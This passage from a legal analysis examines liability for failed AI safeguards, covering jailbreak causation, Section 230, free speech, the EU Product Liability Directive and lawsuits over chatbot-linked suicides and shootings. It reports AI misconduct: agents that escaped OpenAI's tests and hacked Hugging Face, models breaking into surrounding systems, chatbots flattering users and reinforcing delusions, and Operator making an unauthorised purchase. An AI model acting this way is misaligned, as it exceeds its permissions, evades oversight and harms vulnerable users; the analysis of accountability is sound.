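A test based on consumer expectations fits the hospital case badly. The consumer was the criminal, who got the ransomware they asked for, and the patient was a bystander. Few people also have a definite expectation of how long a safeguard should withstand an expert's attack. Ramakrishnan argues that the law should consider what society expects of a model, not only what its consumers expect.

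The risk-utility test compares the dangers of a design with its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In many states, the injured person must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. For an AI model, the alternative could be the same model with a classifier, a different system prompt or parental controls, so the injured person doesn't have to show how to train a new model.

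Anthropic's early experiments with classifiers are an example of good evidence for an alternative, because they measured both how much the classifiers reduced successful attacks and how much they increased refusals and computing power. A developer that left out similar classifiers would have to explain why those increases were too large. The prototype that refused nearly half of ordinary traffic would not be a reasonable alternative for a public chatbot. The patient would also need results for cybersecurity, where harmful and harmless requests are much harder to tell apart.

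The alternative must have been feasible when the developer released the model. GPT-6 Astra refuses far more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but that doesn't prove Sol was defective. American evidence rules also generally stop claimants from using repairs made after an injury to prove a defect, so companies aren't punished for improving their products.

### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a danger it knew or should have known about. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" probably wouldn't be enough if the developer knew that the chatbot's crisis safeguards weakened in long conversations. The claimant must normally show that a proper warning would have made a difference.

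Warnings to deployers may matter more. Anthropic largely dealt with Fable 5's weaknesses in conversations about suicide by changing the system prompt of its own chat service, so a business that builds a companion app on the model needs to know about those weaknesses. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a paper on EU law, argues that the original developer generally shouldn't be liable for risks that arise only from how a customer applies a model, unless the developer gave inadequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

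Warning users would not have helped the hospital patient, and it may not help someone in crisis. A warning also generally doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the developer could reasonably have made safer.

### Does a jailbreak break the chain of causation?

In the hospital case, the developer's best argument may be that the criminal caused the injury. Courts call the criminal's act an intervening cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to let the defendant escape liability if the misuse was unforeseeable. They think developers will often struggle to show that it was, because many have publicly warned about serious misuse.

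The safeguard weakens the argument further. A developer builds a cyber classifier because it expects people to ask for malware, and red-teams the classifier because it expects them to use jailbreaks. Under a long-standing rule, a third party's act doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The developer needn't have foreseen the exact wording of the jailbreak, because, as Choi writes, the precise manner of injury is unimportant if the developer should have foreseen the general kind of harm.

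But a developer isn't necessarily negligent just because the misuse was foreseeable. If the criminal used a well-known attack that worked in 10 minutes, a jury could easily find the safeguard inadequate. If experts had tested the safeguard for thousands of hours without finding a way around it, the developer probably took reasonable care, and the patient's negligence claim should fail even though the jailbreak caused the injury.

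Some misuse should not lead to liability. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model is so good at teaching programming that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. It would be unreasonable to expect the developer to prevent this by making the model a worse teacher. Courts may also refuse to let juries consider misuse claims. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ on this, as they do on whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings.

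Choi thinks a developer has a stronger argument against liability if someone else retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. This argument is convincing when a university carelessly retrains a medical model, but less so when a criminal removes the refusal training from an open-weight model. Developers know that people with modest skills can do this, so the removal is foreseeable. The dispute would then be about whether releasing the weights was reasonable.

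A developer might also blame the model, arguing that an autonomous agent did something nobody could have predicted. Mukherjee and Chang warn that autonomy can shield the people behind a system by obscuring what they intended and could foresee. They suggest that courts examine a system's safety architecture as evidence of the care those people took. Choi finds the autonomy argument unpersuasive because the developer chose to release an unpredictable system without proper controls. A California law, AB 316, bars defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

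### Suicide as an intervening act

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the chain of causation. They made exceptions if the defendant had custody or care of the person, as a jail or hospital does, or if the defendant's wrongdoing had caused a mental state in which the person could not control their actions. Many courts now put more weight on whether the death was foreseeable.

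A developer can argue that it had no custody of the user and that the law doesn't generally require anyone to rescue a stranger. If the chatbot encouraged the user or reinforced a delusion, the family can answer that the developer's own product increased the danger. Choi notes that courts are more willing to find a duty in such cases. A developer that built crisis safeguards will also find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

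The family would still have to show that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot. The person may have been ill for years before using it, and the transcripts may show both good and bad replies. A chatbot that repeatedly urged someone to get help before giving one bad answer is different from one that encouraged self-harm for weeks. Reasonable care also depends on what the user disclosed. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who truthfully says they are a lawyer researching AI liability, discusses how a model should respond to a depressed person, and later dies by suicide. Unless there were other signs of danger, it would be hard to call the developer careless.

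### Must a developer warn a user's possible victims?

In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. These steps can include warning the victim or calling the police. Other states have adopted narrower versions of this duty or rejected it.

A British criminal case raises the same question about chatbots. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes how Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. It replied, "That's very wise." Police later arrested him at Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not focus on the chatbot company's liability.

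The argument for a duty to report threats is that the developer may be the only one who knows of the threat and can pass it on with little effort. But a chatbot company isn't a therapist, and it handles far more conversations than any therapist could. Most automated flags would be false, so reporting every one would send the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting, and could discourage others from seeking help.

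Courts could avoid much of this by limiting the duty to threats that a human reviewer has read and judged credible. OpenAI's reviewers already make such judgements when they decide whether to refer a threat to the police. If a reviewer had identified both the user and the intended victim and the developer then did nothing, the developer's position would be close to the therapist's. But a company could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers, so courts would also have to consider whether having none was reasonable.

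### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, protects online services from many lawsuits over content that other people provide. Under it, a social network usually isn't liable for defamation in its users' posts. A developer could argue that its model only recombines text that others wrote, in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine displays extracts from websites.

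The argument against immunity under Section 230 is that the model composes the answer. The statute doesn't protect a company from claims over content it helped create, and neither the user nor the people who wrote the training data wrote the chatbot's reply. Choi reports substantial doubts that the statute covers AI output. Courts have also allowed more claims about product design, such as addictive features, that don't depend on what any particular post says.

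The case against immunity seems much stronger, at least for newly generated text and code. Section 230 might still protect a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word, or a social network that hosts an AI-generated image posted by a user. So in the Grok affair, it would matter whether a claim concerned making the images or hosting them.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits both government censorship and liability for speech. Developers can argue that a chatbot's answers are speech, or at least that users have a right to receive them. Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for dangerous ideas or mistakes in books. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected claims by two readers who sued the publisher of a mushroom guide after relying on it and becoming seriously ill. If a jury could punish a developer for any harmful answer, the developer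 might make its model refuse to discuss suicide, drugs or war at all.

Claimants can reply that no person chose the words or meant to express anything by them. They can also base their claim on the product's design, such as missing parental controls, rather than on any idea it expressed. Some speech has little or no protection, including speech that is part of a crime. In 1997 another appeals court let a case proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher accepted for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help criminals.

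The free-speech defence is strongest when the complaint is that a chatbot discussed a disturbing subject with an adult. It is much weaker when an agent breaks into a computer, since using text instructions doesn't turn hacking into speech. Suicide cases fall in between, because a plaintiff may object to a missing safety feature, such as a referral to a helpline, or argue that the chatbot should have said something less bleak, which comes closer to regulating ideas.

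### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, includes software in its definition of a product. According to its introductory text, reproduced by Lexaris, this applies even when people use the software through the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so a developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is mere information, like the text of an e-book, while a claimant would argue that the software producing the advice was defective.

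The rules cover products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a cut-off that a May 2026 correction moved from 9 December. A model already on sale there by then probably stays under the older rules unless someone substantially modifies it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. This could matter a great deal to a company that sells a standalone safety classifier, because a classifier that lets a dangerous request through has failed at its only purpose.

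In the EU, the injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets more help than in the United States. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. Claimants in many European countries otherwise lack the broad access to an opponent's files that American claimants have. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns companies that the disclosed evidence may include advice from their in-house lawyers, which many member states don't treat as privileged. Courts must also presume some points unless the developer disproves them.

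| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
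| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption about obvious malfunctions resembles the doctrine Ramakrishnan wants American courts to adopt. The presumption about complexity may matter most for AI, because even a developer can't always explain why its model gave a particular answer.

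A developer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This would rarely work for jailbreaks in general, because testers keep finding them, but it might work for a completely new kind of attack. If the developer still controls the product after launch, knowledge gained since then also counts. A developer also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after launch if its own update, or its failure to supply a necessary one, caused the defect. A company that runs its model on its own servers therefore has to keep repairing the safeguards.

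A third party's act doesn't reduce the developer's liability if a defect also contributed to the damage. In the hospital case, the patient would still have to prove that the safeguard was defective, but the developer could not reduce the damages by blaming the criminal. A court may reduce the damages if the injured person was also at fault.

Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not for property used only for professional purposes or any data used for professional purposes. The patient could therefore sue, but the hospital company could not. Someone who lost family photos to the ransomware could claim, but someone who lost savings to a fraudster using a model probably could not.

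The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model would normally qualify. A large company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers might not, because a free product counts as commercial if the company supplies it in the course of business. A business that builds exempt software into its own commercial product is liable for defects the software causes in that product.

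In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a link between a developer's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. The hospital would therefore have to rely on its own country's ordinary law, without those presumptions.

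Member states must write the product liability rules into national law by 9 December 2026. An August 2026 update to Covington (2025) listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having done so. At about the same time, Reed Smith counted twelve more countries with draft laws and found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany has since adopted its law, which covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

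National laws will also differ. Finland plans to keep denying companies the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps that defence for most products. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for the presumption about technical complexity, which may conflict with the directive. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

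## What have courts and state attorneys general done so far?

Most lawsuits over failed AI safeguards so far have been filed in the United States. Judges have decided which claims may go ahead, but no court appears to have ruled after a trial on whether an AI developer's safeguards were adequate. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case generally assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so a claim that survives this stage may still fail once the developer presents its evidence.

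| Case | Subject | Status and latest major step |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old's suicide | Settled in January 2026, after a May 2025 ruling let most claims go ahead |
| Raine and the other coordinated California cases | Suicides, delusions and other harm to users | Pending; a judge grouped the cases in February 2026 |
| Connecticut murder-suicide | A man's killing of his mother and himself | Pending; a federal judge let one case proceed in April 2026 |
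| Stalking case | An alleged stalker's use of ChatGPT | Interim ruling only; the judge kept the man's account blocked |
| Florida State University shooting | The gunman's use of ChatGPT | Pending; OpenAI has moved to dismiss |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI's decision not to alert the police | Alleged |
| Florida, eight other states, California | Safety claims, children's data, testing of agents | Alleged; filed in June, October and November 2026 |

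### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service whose bots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that the company had made its bots seem human and offered them to children without adequate protection. In a memorandum accompanying the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), her lawyers call the case the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company.

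In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the bots' answers. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the answers were speech, so the company could argue the point again later with more evidence.

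In 2024, Google rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed the company's technology. Garcia alleged that Google had also helped build the underlying model and knew of the danger. Google replied that it had not designed or managed the app. Conway let Garcia pursue claims that Google had supplied a component of a defective product and had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. She did not find that Google had done either, but her ruling means a company may have to defend itself in court over an app that another business runs.

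In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on terms they did not publish. No jury therefore considered whether the safeguards were adequate, and other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots in November 2025, possibly in response to the litigation.

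### What OpenAI's safeguards allegedly detected in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. They later added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed ChatGPT's rules on suicide in the year before his death so that it would continue the conversation instead of refusing.

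OpenAI denied responsibility in its formal answer in November 2025, attributing the harm to misuse and to unauthorised or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. Its terms barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it, and that his parents had quoted the conversations selectively.

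Both sides' figures could be correct. ChatGPT may have referred Adam to help many times while the flags on his messages triggered no further action. A court would need to know whether OpenAI's system scored the messages as they arrived, what confidence level prompted a response, and what that response was.

Twenty-three high-confidence flags on one account are far better evidence of danger than a single flag, and a system that counted flags by account could have put Adam near the top of the review queue. OpenAI could reasonably say that it can't have a person investigate every flag, since most are false, but this argument is much weaker when one account is flagged repeatedly.

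The argument from OpenAI's terms also has limits, because a ban on unsupervised teenagers protects few of them unless the company checks ages. OpenAI introduced parental controls and age prediction only after Adam's death. A 1974 ruling by California's Supreme Court allows claimants in strict liability cases to use such later improvements as evidence, which is unusual among states. The family could use these features to argue that a safer design had been possible, but they would still have to show that it was feasible while Adam was using ChatGPT.

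### Twelve cases under one judge

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, and their lawyers asked the courts to handle those cases together with Raine. The lawyers say people were "injured or killed" through their use of ChatGPT, and they blame design features including a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with users and constant encouragement to keep talking.

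The group had grown to twelve cases by the time Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. It is known as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. One judge manages the cases before trial, which should prevent courts in different counties from ruling differently on the same legal questions.

OpenAI supported coordination. Adam's father, Matthew Raine, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her. Murphy did not give the parties' reasons in his order, but a family with an early case would have good reason to fear delay. He paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, and until then barred further arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient. He did not address in the order whether ChatGPT was defective.

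According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the existing group of cases. They had already filed a dozen suits against OpenAI in California.

### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

First County Bank's case concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The bank alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid belief that his mother was part of a plot against him. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a separate case over the deaths to proceed, without deciding whether ChatGPT had caused the killing.

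Adams had not agreed to OpenAI's terms and, according to the bank, had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI can still argue that Soelberg's illness or his own decision caused her death, but it can't say that she misused the product.

In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her and that OpenAI failed to act on warnings about him. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked. This was an interim order, which a judge can issue without deciding who will win, and it burdened OpenAI very little compared with the harm the woman feared. Still, it is a rare example of a court requiring a developer to keep a particular safeguard in place.

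Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, and a victim's family has sued OpenAI over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI has moved to dismiss the suit and has said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available elsewhere and did not encourage illegal activity. This argument about uplift could defeat the claim if the gunman would have acted the same way without the chatbot, but it doesn't fully address a claim that the conversations as a whole should have alerted OpenAI to the danger.

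OpenAI had more warning before the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It has confirmed that it banned the shooter's account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the police. It decided not to because it saw no credible and imminent plan. The shooter later opened a second account. The family of a badly wounded girl sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026, alleging that the company knew of the danger and should have reported it. Other families later sued in California.

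In this case, a safeguard detected the danger and people at OpenAI considered it, so the dispute is mainly about their judgement. The decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time, when the reviewers presumably saw many violent accounts whose owners never hurt anyone. A court would need to know how many accounts looked equally dangerous and what OpenAI did about them. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring people to the police, which suggests it no longer thinks the old threshold was right.

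### Florida's ten claims

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public without representing a particular injured person. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI in its *Complaint* (2026) of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable despite knowing that it encouraged self-harm, helped mass shooters and made teenagers dependent on it. The state also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he pushed out the GPT-4o model without enough safety review.

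| Legal theory | Number of claims | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices | 4 | OpenAI misled consumers, offered children a dangerous product and collected their data without parental consent |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | OpenAI failed to test ChatGPT properly and ignored its own scientists' warnings |
| Strict product liability | 2 | ChatGPT's design was defective, and OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers |
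| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | Consumers relied on false statements that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers |
| Public nuisance | 1 | ChatGPT endangered the health and safety of the whole community |

Florida wants a jury trial, damages, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It also wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, including collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

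### Eight more states

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix write that the suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages. The states mainly claim that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful. They allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Their secondary claim is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and Montana also relies on its privacy law.

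The states cite easily bypassed safeguards, whistleblower warnings and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say OpenAI did not keep. They also argue that the company used flattery and imitated human emotion to keep people talking. Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

According to Bernard and Hendrix, OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. If its protections are better than its competitors', that would help OpenAI show reasonable care. It would not fully answer a deception claim, because even the best safeguards in the industry can fall short of what a company told parents about them.

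With Florida's suit, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims, and they may well disagree. A ruling in Idaho that ChatGPT is a product, for example, would not bind a court in Kansas. If the courts did disagree, OpenAI would have to satisfy the strictest of the nine or offer different versions of ChatGPT in different states.

### California's suit over testing

In September 2025, after the Raines sued OpenAI, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by his talks with Altman and the company's response, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a different problem, the agents that escaped from its tests and hacked Hugging Face.

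Other states had reacted to the hack in August. A group of 15 demanded explanations from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In a letter quoted by City & State PA (2026), attorneys general told Altman that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

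In his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that the models had escaped. He says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company misled the public about how closely it supervised these tests, and that it gave investigators little beyond public information and heavily edited documents.

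Removing safeguards for a test isn't careless in itself, and the UK AI Security Institute does it too. But a tester who removes one safeguard has to rely more on the others, so Bonta's stronger argument is that OpenAI did not contain or monitor the agents properly. If the figure of 80 is right, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that another escape was unforeseeable. A court would still need to know how serious the incidents were, since briefly leaving an assigned folder is very different from breaking into another company.

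OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He said that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. His first point may help to show that nobody yet knows how to prevent such behaviour completely, but if every lab knew about the problem, OpenAI had more reason to build a secure testing environment.

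### Why California did not lead with SB 53

The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites two laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, that predate the state's new AI safety law, SB 53. It does not cite SB 53, which penalises large developers that break their own safety frameworks, although Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that he accuses the company of lacking the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

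The title page doesn't rule out SB 53 altogether, because California's Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. But the older laws avoid some of SB 53's limits. Mission Local reports that the state did not think the Hugging Face incident met SB 53's reporting threshold. Under that law, a loss of control generally counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody.

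Public nuisance means unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public health or safety. It is useful to Bonta because a court can order a company to remove a continuing danger before more people are hurt. American courts disagree about how far nuisance law covers products. A California appeals court held paint makers liable in 2017 for promoting lead paint they knew to be dangerous, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021. California is therefore a relatively favourable place for such a claim, although a series of cyberattacks is an unusual kind of nuisance.

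### Why deception may be easier to prove than a defect

Florida's complaint shows the difference between the two theories. To prove deception, the state has to identify a statement or omission that was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The complaint cites, as one example, OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The state could compare that statement with OpenAI's test results and internal warnings, and would not need to prove that a different design would have saved a particular child.

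To show a design defect, Florida argues that ChatGPT was less safe than consumers expected, that its dangers outweighed its benefits and that safer designs were feasible. Each argument requires evidence about a complicated system that millions of people use in different ways, and OpenAI can answer with evidence about users' illnesses and other parts of their lives. Florida describes a safer design only vaguely, suggesting that OpenAI leave out the "harm-causing features", listen to its scientists and keep its safety research teams. The last two steps might have led to a better design, but they don't specify one. Specific proposals, such as ending a conversation after repeated high-confidence flags, would be much easier to test.

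Deception claims also avoid some of the likely defences. OpenAI wrote its own advertisements, so it can't blame them on a user or an unpredictable model. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. Internal documents that are ambiguous in a negligence case can be more damaging here. A record of a known weakness might show that engineers were diligent, but it would look bad beside an advertisement that promised safety.

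Still, a deception claim can fail if the statement is too vague to be true or false. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" may be little more than a slogan. OpenAI could defend "helps keep teens safe" by pointing to any protection that helps at all. A claim that a chatbot blocks 99% of dangerous requests would be much easier to disprove. Florida's separate fraud claim is harder to prove than its consumer protection claim because the state alleges that consumers relied on the statements.

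Winning the deception claims might also do little for safety, because OpenAI could comply by adding warnings and making more modest promises without changing the model. Florida and California therefore ask for orders that would change what the company does as well as what it tells people.

### What the remedies could amount to

The size of a civil penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. At Florida's maximum of $10,000 per violation, OpenAI would owe $100,000 if the court counted ten misleading advertisements, or $100 million if it counted 10,000 misled users. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Headwaters Wire. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000. Florida says OpenAI is worth over $850 billion, so a court order on how the company tests agents would matter far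 more than a $400,000 penalty.

Families in the private suits want compensation, and some also want changes to the product. The Raines, for instance, asked the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, offer parental controls and automatically end conversations about self-harm. OpenAI has voluntarily introduced versions of some of these measures, but it could weaken them unless a court order or settlement prevents it.

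### The social media cases

Recent cases against social media companies are the closest guide to what a jury might do. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about child safety on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million in civil penalties. New Mexico's law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. The same week, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over design features that had allegedly harmed a young woman who began using their platforms as a child. It awarded her $6 million.

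The verdicts suggest that juries will hold technology companies liable under either theory, though the state won far more in its deception case than one person did in an injury case. The Los Angeles verdict also shows that a claimant can persuade a jury that design features contributed to psychological harm, even when the harm has other causes. OpenAI's opponents have borrowed arguments from these cases. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states' claims about flattery and emotional dependency closely resemble earlier claims about features that keep people on social media.

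The comparison with social media helps claimants because a chatbot writes its own answers, while a social network mostly shows what other people post. But it also helps OpenAI. Social media companies chose features such as endless scrolling and can remove them, whereas nobody can remove every harmful answer a model might give. A chatbot may also have urged a user many times to get help, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine.

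Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026, and OpenAI may eventually do the same. A settlement could bring safer settings for teenagers much sooner than years of trials and appeals would. But as in Garcia, it would not give other developers a court judgment on how good a safeguard has to be.

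## How should responsibility be divided among developer, deployer and user?

In most of the lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI both trained the model and runs the product. But often one company trains the model, another builds a product on it, and a user misuses the product. A starting point for dividing responsibility among them is a principle the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested in 1970, that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution.

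Suppose a thousand businesses run customer-service chatbots on the same model, and the model tends to invent discounts. Each business could add a filter for $20,000, or $20 million in total. The developer could retrain the model for $2 million, so the developer should bear the cost. But if one airline's chatbot gets the airline's refund rules wrong, the airline can fix it for $20,000, while the developer would have to learn a thousand refund policies to prevent that kind of mistake. Which company should pay therefore depends on which can prevent the particular harm at the lowest cost.

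### A model sold directly to consumers

A developer that sells its model directly to consumers controls the training, the classifiers, the app and the logs, and it can correct a fault for every user at once, so it is usually the party that can prevent harm most easily. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter had logged Operator into a grocery account with access to payment details. Withholding the login would have prevented the purchase but would also have made the agent much less useful. OpenAI had built a safeguard to make Operator ask before taking any irreversible step, so users had good reason to rely on that safeguard.

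### A business that customises a model

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before travelling. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages in February 2024. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one page against another.

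The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but Calabresi's test leads to the same result because Air Canada wrote the policy and could have cheaply checked the chatbot's answers against it.

Responsibility is harder to divide when the fault lies in the model. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a template bill for US states written by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, rests partly on the argument that deployers accept risks they have little ability to test. A deployer can send the model thousands of trial requests, but it can't inspect the training data or the developer's internal test results.

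Developers can reply that the deployer knows the setting. A company that runs a companion app for teenagers knows who its users are, chooses the system prompt and decides which features to offer. Mock and colleagues' tests with simulated teenagers support both sides. A deployer could have prevented a large share of the failures by adding a few sentences to the system prompt, but more than half would have remained.

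OpenAI found an even larger effect when it tested whether its models would break into the systems around them. Running the models with ChatGPT's own software and system prompt could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. But OpenAI knew far more about the models when it wrote that software than an ordinary deployer would.

A sensible division would make the developer responsible for weaknesses that appear in many settings, and the deployer responsible for those it could have found by testing its own product. If the developer knew of a weakness and didn't disclose it, the developer should bear the loss even if an unusually thorough deployer might have found the problem. A deployer that ignored a clear warning shouldn't be able to pass the loss back to the developer.

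### When the vendor makes the decision

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant sells AI software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software, that he was rejected each time, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the main discrimination claims proceed. She accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

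Lin's approach makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and a small one may hire too few people to notice a pattern. Workday can compare results across all its customers. An employer still chooses to use the software and can check whom the software rejects, so the employer should remain liable alongside the vendor.

### A user who jailbreaks the model

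Someone who jailbreaks a model to hurt others should be the first to pay damages, because they could have prevented the harm simply by not doing it. But the threat of damages does little to deter a criminal who expects to stay anonymous or has no money, so the law also needs to give a reason to act to whoever could prevent the harm next most easily, usually the developer or deployer. Whether that party is liable depends on the earlier questions of reasonable care and foreseeable misuse.

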